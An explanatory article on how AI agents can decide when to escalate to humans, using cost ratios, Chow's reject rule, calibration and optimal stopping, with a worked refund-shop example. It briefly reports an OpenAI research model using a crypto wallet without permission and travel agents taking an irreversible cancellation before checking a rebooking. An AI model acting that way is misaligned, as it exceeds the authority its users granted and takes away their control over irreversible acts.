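# Training AI agents to ask for help at the right time: escalation thresholds learned from feedback

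## What it means for an agent to escalate, and the two errors it can make

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation by acting on other systems, for example by editing files, sending emails, placing orders or moving money. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system "equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". A chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence, which the reader may catch, but an agent may delete a file or pay the wrong account. Agents also work under less human oversight, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points out, so they have more room to misread what their users want.

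An agent escalates when it hands a decision to a person or a stronger system. An agent that never escalates makes all its mistakes unsupervised, while one that always escalates saves nobody any work. A simple rule between these extremes is to escalate when the agent's estimated chance of being right falls below a fixed number, called the escalation threshold. People can calculate the threshold by comparing how bad it is to miss a needed escalation with how bad it is to make an unnecessary one, or they can learn it from the record of past requests for help.

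### Four forms of escalation

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy and then pays or declines the refund. It can escalate in four ways.

An agent can ask a clarifying question when a fact is missing. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for work that people and agents share, gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends a human colleague a short question with fixed options, plus a default that applies if nobody answers in time.

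An agent can escalate by requesting approval for a specific action and waiting for a yes or no. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which coding agents help scientists run computing jobs. By default, the agents edit files inside the user's project without asking, but they need the user's confirmation to write elsewhere in the home directory or to submit a job.

An agent can hand over the whole case and stop working on it, so the next person needs to know where things stand. CHAP's handoff message, meant for a human operator at the end of a shift, includes a task summary, the current status, the next action, any blockers and the policy constraints in force. The recipient can also be a machine. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small language model that passes a problem to a larger one partway through its reasoning, once success looks unlikely.

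The agent can instead stop and explain why. The explanation is part of escalating. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, gives no credit to an agent that silently halts halfway through a task.

Two older terms overlap with these forms. Abstention means declining to answer, regardless of who decides instead. Deferral means passing the case to a particular expert, so the decision to defer also depends on that expert's accuracy and cost, as it depends on the larger model's error rate in Shaikh's analysis.

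### Acting is also a decision

An agent's log shows when it asked for help, but seldom when it could have asked and went ahead instead. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) observes that every tool call, reply or saved change contains a choice not to escalate. So an agent has a threshold of some kind even if nobody set one. To measure it in eight language models, the researchers gave each model prediction tasks, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and told it how accurate the prediction was likely to be. They then estimated the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano. A firm that swapped one for the other would change its staff's workload a good deal, even if it changed no threshold setting.

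Because the choice of whether to escalate is implicit, a model can also fail to make it at all. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models whether to go ahead with a proposed action, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often in the second setting, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A likely reason is that the models were asked outright in the first setting but had to raise the question themselves in the second.

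An agent can also escalate too late. Liu and colleagues describe a travel agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight first, which was the one step they could not reverse, and told the user only after finding no suitable seat.

### The two errors

Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 requests. Each human review costs $3 (the escalation cost), and each wrong decision costs $30 (the error cost), whether the agent pays a refund that the policy excludes or refuses one that it covers. The agent's true chance of deciding correctly is 0.98 on 600 of the requests, 0.92 on another 300, and 0.70 on the remaining 100. For simplicity, assume the human reviewer is always right.

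Each request then ends up in one of four cells:

| | The agent's own decision would be right | The agent's own decision would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent acts alone** | Correct action, no extra cost | Missed escalation: $30 |
| **The agent escalates** | Unneeded escalation: $3 | Needed escalation: $3, and no error |

A missed escalation is a case in which the agent acted alone and was wrong. An unneeded escalation is a request for help on a case the agent would have got right alone. Escalations are judged unneeded in hindsight, so asking can still have been reasonable. The agent would be right on more than half of the 100 hardest requests, so most escalations in that group turn out unneeded, but sending them to a reviewer may still be the sensible policy. A reviewer's answer shows which cell of the table an escalated case belongs in, but the two cells of the top row, where the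 agent acted alone, can look identical until a customer complains.

Because the agent cannot see which column a request is in, it relies on its confidence, an estimate from 0 to 1 of its chance of being right on this case. The escalation threshold is the confidence below which it escalates, and the ratio of the two costs determines where the threshold should be set. Raising the threshold makes the agent escalate more often, which reduces missed escalations but increases unneeded ones. It also lowers coverage, the share of cases the agent handles without help.

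All of this depends on whether the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. If an agent is calibrated, nine in ten of the cases it rates at 0.9 turn out right. An agent's average confidence can match its overall accuracy even when its estimates are far off on particular tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's escalations that the model put its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But it was 38 percentage points too pessimistic on one set of loan decisions and 27 points too optimistic on one set of judgements about toxic comments. A threshold applied to such estimates would send reviewers many of the wrong cases.

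An agent that always acts or always asks avoids one of the two errors entirely, so measuring only that error makes the agent look better than it is. Liu and colleagues therefore built 263 pairs of tasks, identical except for one detail that makes acting wrong in the second version, and gave credit only when an agent handled both correctly. The best of 17 models handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Measuring how often an agent asks is not enough either. In the tests reported in *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask for clarification, methods that queried vague instructions about equally often differed substantially in how well they judged when a question was necessary.

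Models also differ in which error they make more often. In Pochampally's comparison with human judgements, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the situations where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of those where most would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. These rates are less certain than they look, because the three annotators agreed unanimously on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. A written rule such as a shop's refund policy settles most disagreements of this kind, but an instruction to tidy up a folder is too vague to settle them.

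### Where the idea comes from

C. K. Chow brought the option of declining to decide into pattern recognition, writing about character-reading machines in 1957 and setting out the general theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The 1970 paper gives the best rule for rejecting a pattern instead of classifying it, and shows how the error rate relates to the rejection rate. The subfield surveyed in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) still uses the same parts, which are a confidence score, a threshold, and penalties for errors and rejections. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's derivation assumes the system has the true probabilities, which are seldom available in real problems. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied a similar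 calculation to software that works alongside a person. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in a middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment when it was high. Horvitz accounted for the burden of bothering a user needlessly, and let the threshold for acting rise when the user was deep in other work.

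### Three reasons to escalate

Chow's rule uses the probability that an answer is correct, while Horvitz's uses the probability that the user wants the service at all. An agent today has to deal with both kinds of uncertainty, and also with whether it has permission to act, which neither probability covers.

The agent may be wrong about a fact, such as whether a parcel arrived damaged or the customer dropped it. Hendrickx and colleagues separate two sources of such errors. In ambiguous cases, the available information does not settle the answer, or the model is too crude to capture the pattern. Novel cases are too unlike anything in the training data for the model's answer to be reliable. Confidence in the ordinary sense is meant to measure doubt about facts, though a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence in a novel case.

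The agent may not know what the user wants. A customer who writes "wrong size, please sort this out" could want a refund or an exchange, and the order record won't show which. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent asked to "find me a shirt". Its confidence may be low because many shirts look alike, in which case it should take care, or because the user named no size or colour, in which case it should ask. A single confidence score cannot distinguish the two cases. Matsnev had models report two numbers, confidence in the next action and doubt about the request, and tested them on simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately vague. Averaged over five models, the F1 score, a combined measure of asking when necessary and only then, was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. It was 36% higher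 than with a stronger baseline, in which the model could see its own earlier confidence reports.

An agent may also need to ask because it lacks authority for an act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines authority as the resources a party may access and the effects it may produce. A user grants an agent part of the user's own authority under stated conditions, and an approval permits a sensitive step or widens the grant. For instance, permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone. Pochampally stresses that this reason to ask can arise even when every fact is known. If a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, the agent may reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. Permanently deleting the thumbnail is a different act, which the same instruction may not authorize.

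Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that skill and authority vary independently, so a strong model may have no right to act and a weak one may hold broad credentials. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reported a case in which a model exceeded its authority. An internal OpenAI research model was working on a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. After failing to get free ones, it used a wallet without permission. The tokens had little real-world value. But even if the model had been certain, and correct, that the wallet would cover the fees, the act would still have been unauthorised, and the two-by-two table would class it as a correct action.

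For that reason, a limit on authority works better as a fixed rule than as a confidence threshold. The directory rule in *PegasusAI Studio* applies however sure the agent is. Its designers worried that an unprompted write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions. An approval gate, a separate check that allows, blocks or escalates each proposed action, can enforce such a rule from outside the model.

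The reason for asking also affects what a system can learn from the answer. An approved permission request and an unneeded escalation leave the same record, in which a person confirmed what the agent proposed. A system trained on such records without the reasons would learn that it could stop asking. CHAP lets an agent attach a category, such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary, when it declines to proceed. Such categories are hard to assign. Pochampally's annotators agreed less on which response was right (asking permission, asking for a fact or refusing) than on whether the agent should hold back at all.

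The refund example leaves out the second and third reasons, because the shop has authorised the agent to decide all 1,000 requests and every customer plainly wants the money back. The only open question is whether the agent decides correctly.

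## How error costs set the threshold

Take a single refund request and let p be the agent's chance of deciding it correctly. If the agent acts alone, it goes wrong with probability 1 − p, and a wrong decision costs $30, so acting costs (1 − p) × $30 on average. Asking a reviewer costs $3 whatever the reviewer answers. The agent should escalate when acting is the dearer of the two:

(1 − p) × error cost > escalation cost

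Dividing by the error cost and rearranging turns this into a limit on p:

p < 1 − escalation cost / error cost

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, which for the shop is 1 − 3/30 = 0.90. At that confidence, ten unreviewed decisions contain one $30 error on average, and reviewing all ten would also cost $30.

When the agent acts alone, its errors cost the shop an average of $0.60 per request in the group where it is right 98% of the time, $2.40 in the 92% group and $9.00 in the 70% group. Only the 70% group's average is higher than the $3 cost of a review, so the agent should escalate those 100 requests and decide the other 900 itself. This assumes, for now, that reviewers never make mistakes.

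| Policy | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | $0 | 66 | $1,980 | $1,980 |
| Threshold 0.90 | 100 | $300 | 36 | $1,080 | $1,380 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 400 | $1,200 | 12 | $360 | $1,560 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | $3,000 | 0 | $0 | $3,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 prevents 24 more errors, which saves $720, but the 300 extra reviews cost $900. The cheapest policy still leaves 36 errors uncaught, and 70 of its 100 escalations are unneeded. Preventing one error saves as much as ten reviews cost, so escalating requests right at 0.90 breaks even although nine in ten of those escalations will be unneeded.

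### Chow's rule and Elkan's cost table

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory, in which the machine minimises its expected loss. Under Chow's rule, if an error costs 1 and a refusal to classify costs c, the machine should refuse whenever its best guess has a probability of at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Errors that push the estimate across the threshold do matter, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain such errors. For language-model agents, DosSantos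 DiSorbo and Ju prove that a threshold of 1 − (escalation cost / error cost) minimises expected cost if confidence is calibrated, and that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) uses a more general table, with a cost for every combination of decision and truth, and picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every entry, doesn't change the decision. With two possible decisions, a single number determines the choice. In the refund table, an unneeded escalation wastes $3. A missed one wastes $27, because the shop loses $30 but saves the $3 review. The agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds 3 / (3 + 27), or 0.10, which is the same as its chance of being right falling below the earlier threshold of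 0.90.

Elkan also recommends estimating the probabilities first and bringing in the costs afterwards. Shaikh says keeping the two separate is practical because the operator can recalculate the threshold when costs change, without retraining anything. Some methods learn the decision to defer directly, so they have to be retrained when costs change.

All the entries in Elkan's table must use the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong. A public data set on German loan applicants came with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Suppose a bank has one customer for each of the four outcomes. It loses 5 on the loan that defaults and earns 1 on the loan that is repaid, for a net loss of 4. A bank with four customers who all borrow and repay earns 4. The banks' results differ by 8,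 but their costs in the table are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. The table counts lost profit as a cost when the bank turns away a good customer, but leaves out the profit earned when the bank lends to one.

The shop would make a similar mistake if it counted a $3 cost for an unneeded escalation but no cost for a needed one, reasoning that the reviewer caught an error. It pays the reviewer either way. At the shop's costs, this mistake is harmless because it only moves the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91. It does more damage when reviews are expensive relative to errors.

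Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, describe such a case in content moderation, where a language model labels posts and videos and people check the doubtful ones. They calculated the cost of a review as the time it took multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate, and the cost of an error as the revenue the firm could expect to lose from customers who leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Under Chow's rule, the model should then ask for a review only when its confidence is below 0.36, where it is more likely to be wrong than right.

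Their cost formula, however, adds the cost of each error the model lets through and subtracts the same amount for each error a reviewer catches, so every catch counts twice. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of text posts, they report an expected cost of $38, against $127 with no review. The test set held 150 errors, which puts the cost of an error at about $0.85 and a review at about $0.54. The 148 reviews alone would then cost about $80. Working back through the formula gives about 100 errors caught. Counting each catch once brings the total to about $123, only about $4 less than with no review. A threshold chosen with the corrected formula might save more, but the reported 71% reduction against the best simpler method can't be taken as actual savings for the firm.

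### When the reviewer can be wrong

Now suppose the reviewer is right with probability q. Escalating still costs $3, but the shop also bears the reviewer's errors, which cost (1 − q) × $30 on average. The agent should escalate when

(1 − p) × error cost > escalation cost + (1 − q) × error cost

which simplifies to

p < q − escalation cost / error cost

With a perfect reviewer, q is 1 and this is Chow's rule. With q = 0.97, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.87. None of the shop's three groups lies between those values, so the agent escalates the same 100 requests. The reviewer gets three of them wrong on average, and the total cost rises from $1,380 to $1,470. Always asking now costs $3,900.

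If the reviewer is no more accurate than the agent, asking always costs more than acting. On the hardest group, where the agent is right 70% of the time, an equally accurate reviewer makes the same number of errors and adds $3 per request, so escalating costs $12 per request, compared with $9 for acting. Escalation saves money only when the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the agent's by more than the ratio of review cost to error cost, which here is ten percentage points. A reviewer with 80% accuracy on this group would therefore only break even.

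The q in the formula is the reviewer's accuracy on the kind of case the agent is thinking of passing on, which can be well below the reviewer's average. In Shaikh's experiment with two language models, the larger model solved 80.9% of 257 programming tasks, but only 55.7% (54 of 97) of those the smaller model had failed. Neither model solved the other 43, so no threshold could have helped with them. A refund reviewer who is right 97% of the time overall might be right only 78% of the time on the hardest group. The shop would then pay $9.60 for each escalation to avoid an expected loss of $9.00. q can also drop as the agent asks more, because people may answer less carefully when requests pile up.

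### Irreversible acts need their own threshold

The $30 error cost is an average over refunds of all sizes. An agent that uses this average for every case will ask for help too often when a mistake would be small and too rarely when it would be large. Chow's rule does not need an average. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that can differ for each case, and the threshold varies with that cost.

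Elkan's example is a bank that decides whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment only if it is at least 84.5% sure that the payment is legitimate, and a $10,000 payment only if it is at least 97.9% sure.

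The refund agent's two kinds of error may also differ in cost. A customer who is wrongly refused can complain and get the money later, but a customer who is wrongly paid rarely returns it. If a wrong payment costs the shop $60 and a wrong refusal costs it $10, the agent should pay on its own only when it is at least 95% sure that the policy covers the refund, but it can refuse when it is 70% sure that the policy does not. The shop might well object to these thresholds, because the $10 leaves out what the refused customer loses.

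The error cost depends more on whether an action can be undone than on almost anything else. Moving the wrong file to the Trash costs perhaps $1 of somebody's time to fix, which is less than the $3 question, so the agent should never ask about it. If permanently deleting the wrong file costs $3,000, the threshold is 0.999. If one deletion in a hundred is permanent and the operator sets a single threshold for all deletions, the average error cost is about $31 and the threshold is 0.90. An agent that is 91% sure would then go ahead with a permanent deletion, at an expected loss of $270, to avoid a $3 question.

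Very high thresholds are also hard to check. To be 95% sure that an agent errs less than once in a thousand cases, an operator needs about 3,000 cases in a row without an error, and few agents carry out that many permanent deletions under observation. For acts like these, requiring approval every time is easier to defend than applying a threshold of 0.999 to a confidence score that nobody has tested at that level.

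### A fixed number of reviewer hours

The calculation so far assumes the shop can buy as many reviews as it likes at $3 each, but many organisations have a fixed staff. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) models this limit as a maximum number of cases each person can handle per batch, such as a working day. Batch length matters because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be far too heavy on particular days.

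Suppose the shop's reviewer has three hours for the 1,000 requests and spends three minutes on each review. That allows 60 reviews, all of which should go to the hardest group. The agent has to decide the other 40 hard requests itself, and the total cost is $1,620. One more review would prevent $9 of expected errors, so while time is short the effective price of an escalation is $9. With that price, the rule gives a threshold of 1 − 9/30 = 0.70, which is exactly where all 100 hard requests fall. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that an optimal rule can break such ties at random, here by escalating each hard request with probability 0.6.

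The shop can also use the price to decide whether to hire. Another hour of reviewing would cost $60 and prevent $180 of errors. The benefit shrinks as the hours increase. The first 100 reviews prevent 0.30 errors each, the next 300 prevent 0.08 each, and the last 600 prevent 0.02 each. Chow proved the general version of this in 1970. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope at any point on the curve of error rate against rejection rate equals the rejection threshold at that point, measured as a chance of error. Multiplying that slope by the cost of an error gives the value of one more review.

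When requests arrive one by one, the cost of escalating changes during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models an agent whose escalations join a queue for human experts. The threshold is again 1 minus a cost ratio, but the numerator is now the marginal cost of escalating, which includes the review and the expected cost of the extra congestion. If ten refund requests are already waiting and each takes three minutes to review, a new one waits half an hour. For a shop that values a customer's waiting time at ten cents a minute, that wait adds $3 to the cost of escalating and lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. Counting delays to later requests would lower it further. In the model, the agent cannot escalate at all once the queue is full.

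Saketos and colleagues used medical exam questions and a simulated expert to compare a method that accounts for the queue of requests with one that ignores it. When the expert cleared each request before the next arrived, accounting for the queue brought no benefit. When requests accumulated, the method that ignored the queue did much worse. The researchers assume that experts are always right, so their model leaves out any loss of accuracy under pressure.

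### Aiming at an error rate instead

Sometimes nobody can name a sensible error cost. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine setting the costs for an autopilot that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. Franc and colleagues mention cases where the two costs come in different units, such as patients harmed and hours of work. Designers can instead set a limit on how often the system may be wrong when it acts alone, and then have it handle as many cases as that limit allows.

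Research on this alternative is called selective prediction. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) describe a system by its coverage, the share of cases it handles itself, and its selective risk, the average loss on those cases. If every error counts equally, selective risk is the error rate on the cases the system handles. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The refund agent has an error rate of 6.6% at full coverage, 4.0% at 90%, and 2.0% at 60%.

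The curve runs from full coverage to the largest coverage possible with no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the zero-error end in an idealised setting, where some rule in a known family classifies every case correctly. If the family is finite, a system can guarantee zero errors and still handle most cases, given enough examples. But even for linear classifiers, a simple infinite family, they constructed a distribution of cases for which a system must reject every case to guarantee zero errors. An agent required to make no errors may therefore ask for help every time.

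Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to meet a less extreme target with an ordinary neural network. Their method needs a confidence score that ranks cases by reliability and a sample of cases with known answers. It tries a threshold, counts the errors among the sample cases above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for bad luck in the sample. If the limit is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, their network was about 93.5% accurate when it classified everything. With a 1% target, it classified about 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The method guarantees with 99.9% probability that the true error rate is within the target, provided that new cases come from the same source as the sample. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective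 Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers a single target fixed in advance.

Franc and colleagues proved that the same form of rule is optimal for minimising total cost, for maximising coverage under a limit on the error rate, and for minimising the error rate at a required coverage. The system acts when the expected loss on a case is below some threshold and refuses when it is above. Only the way of finding the threshold differs. Requiring a given coverage limits the share of cases that can be sent for review, and Chow had already offered a version of this aim in 1957, as the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

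Aiming for a set error rate instead of the lowest cost can still raise the total cost, because an error rate is an average. Suppose the shop allows the refund agent an error rate of 5%. At a threshold of 0.90 the rate is only 4%, so the agent can take on another 36 of the hardest requests before the average reaches 5%, although it gets three in ten of these wrong. Each of them costs the shop an expected $9 in errors and saves a $3 review, so the total rises from $1,380 to $1,596. If more easy requests came in one week, the same target would let the agent decide even more of the hard ones alone, while a threshold based on costs would stay the same.

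When the shop can state its costs even roughly, the cost ratio is a better basis for the threshold than a target error rate. A target error rate makes more sense when a contract or regulator sets the limit, or when the people affected need a promise about how often the system will be wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes another option for unknown costs: capping the share of rejected cases, with separate caps for the positive and negative classes if the two kinds of error differ in seriousness.

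A target error rate can also imply a cost per error that nobody has stated. If the shop insists on a 2% error rate, the agent must escalate the 300 requests on which it is 92% reliable. Paying $3 per request to remove an 8% chance of error makes sense only if an error costs at least $37.50. A manager who thinks that figure is far too high has a reason to relax the target.

### Asking partway through a task

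An agent with several steps ahead of it can also gather more evidence before deciding whether to ask. On one of the hardest refund requests, the agent's confidence is 0.70, and escalating immediately costs $3. Suppose that for ten cents it can first look up the courier's delivery record, which will raise its confidence to 0.95 two times in three and lower it to 0.20 one time in three. Its average confidence after the lookup is still 0.70, but at 0.95 it can act, at an expected cost of $1.50, and at 0.20 it escalates for $3. Including the lookup, the average cost is $2.10, which is 90 cents less than escalating immediately.

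Shaikh analyses this choice as a problem in optimal stopping, the branch of probability theory about when to stop collecting evidence and act. A small model works on a problem for a fixed number of steps, each at a small cost. At every step it updates its confidence that the finished answer will be right, and it may hand the problem to a larger model that is right with probability q. The simplest rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, and escalates when confidence falls below

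q − escalation cost / error cost + cost of the remaining steps / error cost

The last term accounts for all the remaining steps the agent must take if it finishes alone. Shaikh calls this threshold myopic because it ignores the possibility of taking one more step and then escalating.

The optimal rule includes that possibility. Shaikh finds the rule by working backwards from the last step, where no more evidence can arrive and the threshold is q minus the cost ratio. At each earlier step, Shaikh compares the cost of escalating immediately with the cost of one more step plus the average cost of deciding optimally afterwards. This gives each step its own threshold.

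The myopic and optimal rules can differ a great deal. In a simulation with 40 steps, the smaller model was right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for an escalation and 0.002 for a step. The myopic threshold began at 0.828, well above the starting confidence of 0.60, so the myopic rule sent 62% of problems to the larger model after one step. The optimal threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75. The optimal rule escalated 40% of problems in total, compared with 68% for the myopic rule. It also had a lower combined penalty for steps and escalations, and got 96.0% of answers right instead of 93.4%.

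The thresholds do not always rise towards the end. When Shaikh made the cost of each step ten times as high, the optimal threshold stayed near 1 for the first 20 steps, fell to about 0.20 near step 37 and climbed back to 0.30 by step 39. Higher step costs favour handing over early, but the information gained from more steps favours waiting, and either effect can be stronger at a given moment.

The proof that a threshold is optimal at every step assumes that the signals at different steps are independent, given whether the final answer will be right. Real models violate this assumption because a model that is uncertain about one word tends to be uncertain about the next. An agent that assumes independence therefore counts nearly the same evidence several times and becomes overconfident. In a simulation with correlated signals, the total cost of Shaikh's method rose from 0.153 to 0.158, still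 below the 0.166 of a rule that escalates at the first sufficiently uncertain word. The analysis also assumes that the larger model is equally accurate on every problem, but the 43 tasks that both models failed contradict this.

Those tasks come from Shaikh's one test on real models. The smaller model had 1.5 billion parameters and the larger 7 billion, and both wrote short programs that the researcher checked by running them. A simple statistical model estimated the smaller model's chance of success from how uncertain it had been so far. With a threshold of 0.5, the system handed 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the answer. It solved 74.7% of all tasks, compared with 62.3% for the smaller model alone. To reach about 75%, the system that could stop early generated 14,841 tokens (pieces of text), while one that let the smaller model finish every answer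 before deciding which to hand over generated 21,273. These totals count tokens from both models equally, although each token from the larger model takes more computing, so the saving in money could be quite different.

Shaikh published three predictions before the test and counts two as confirmed. The first was that escalating partway through an answer would give better accuracy for the same number of tokens than either waiting for a finished answer or choosing a model before starting. The test supported the first comparison but did not include the second. The confidence estimate also became better at separating successes from failures as the answer grew. The third prediction, that the advantage would shrink as calibration worsened, has not been tested. The experiment used the same threshold at every step, so it supports stopping early but does not show whether a changing threshold is worth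 the added complexity.

In this model, the steps before a handover use a little computing and have no other effect. An agent that acts on other systems can delay a handover in the same way only while its steps have no lasting effect. The travel agent that had to rebook a window seat could have searched for seats with very little computing while the old booking was still in place. The last good time for it to ask for help was just before it cancelled the flight.

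### When the costs are unknown or disputed

The shop does not know exactly what an error costs. Its $30 figure may be a guess, and the true cost could be half or twice that. The table shows the total cost of each policy at $15, $30 and $60 per error, assuming reviewers never make mistakes.

| Policy | Error really costs $15 | Error really costs $30 | Error really costs $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $990 | $1,980 | $3,960 |
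| Threshold 0.90 | $840 | $1,380 | $2,460 |
| Threshold 0.95 | $1,380 | $1,560 | $1,920 |
| Always ask | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

If an error really costs $30 but the shop believes $60, it sets the threshold at 0.95 and pays $1,560 instead of $1,380, or 13% more. If it believes $15, it sets the threshold at 0.80, which leads to the same decisions as 0.90, so it pays nothing extra. The worst case is believing $30 when an error really costs $60. The shop then pays $2,460 instead of $1,920, or 28% more. For any error cost between $10 and $75, a threshold of 0.90 still costs less than never asking or always asking.

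These results depend on how the agent's confidence is distributed across requests. Suppose instead that it is spread evenly between 0.70 and 1.00. With a true error cost of $30, the best threshold gives a total of $2,500. Assuming $60 raises the total to $2,625, which is 5% more, while assuming $15 raises it to $3,000, which is 20% more and no better than always asking. Overestimating the error cost is less expensive here because doubling the assumed cost moves the threshold by only 0.05, while halving it moves the threshold by 0.10, and with evenly spread requests the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best threshold. In the shop's own case, overestimating is more expensive because 300 requests sit just above the threshold, at 0.92. An operator who is unsure of the costs should therefore check how many requests lie between the thresholds that the competing estimates imply,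 since the choice of estimate hardly matters if there are few.

An estimate that is off by a factor of two is thus tolerable in most settings like this one. Some costs are far more uncertain. A leaked customer database, for example, might cost anywhere from thousands to millions of dollars, and the corresponding thresholds are all so close to 1 that the agent's confidence is not precise enough to distinguish them. In such cases, a rule that always requires approval avoids the calculation. Bachar and colleagues, who use fixed cost figures, acknowledge that costs also vary within a single kind of work, depending on the severity of the error and the expertise of the reviewer.

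Other disagreements are about whose losses count, and better estimates will not settle them. A wrongly refused refund may cost the shop $30 and the customer $300. The threshold is 0.90 if only the shop's loss counts and 0.99 if the customer's does, and at 0.99 the agent would send all 1,000 requests to a reviewer.

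## How an agent estimates its chance of being right

The formulas so far assume that p, the agent's true chance of being right, is known. Nobody can observe p for a single request, so the agent or the software around it must estimate it. The estimate may be too high or too low, which is poor calibration. It may also fail to separate the requests the agent gets right from those it gets wrong, which is poor discrimination. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

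### Sources of a confidence score

A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every candidate token. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives a confidence score with very little extra computation, though many commercial services do not expose these numbers. The score also mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing but split the probability between them. One remedy, which the paper traces to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), is to show the model its own answer and measure the probability it gives to the word "True".

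Token probabilities do even worse when the task has many steps. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) ran three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. A score from token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70. They also trained probes, simple statistical models that predict success from the numbers a language model computes internally as it works. In each of the nine combinations of model and task, the better of their two probes beat the token score, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84. A probe requires past runs with known outcomes and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions still works on long tasks with tools, so an operator should expect to train one on the agent's own runs.

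Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage, which adds only a few words of output. Small models do this badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or not. Larger models give percentages that better separate right answers from wrong ones. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on long web-research tasks, and the percentages stated at the end had an average AUROC of 0.85.

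Agreement among repeated samples is the share of attempts that reach the same answer. It suits short factual answers, but ten samples take ten times as much compute as one. Programs rarely match word for word, so *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares them by textual similarity. The refund agent could draft its decision ten times before paying anyone, but an agent whose steps change files or accounts cannot simply repeat the whole run. The samples can also all agree on a wrong answer, for example when the model misreads the shop's policy in the same way each time.

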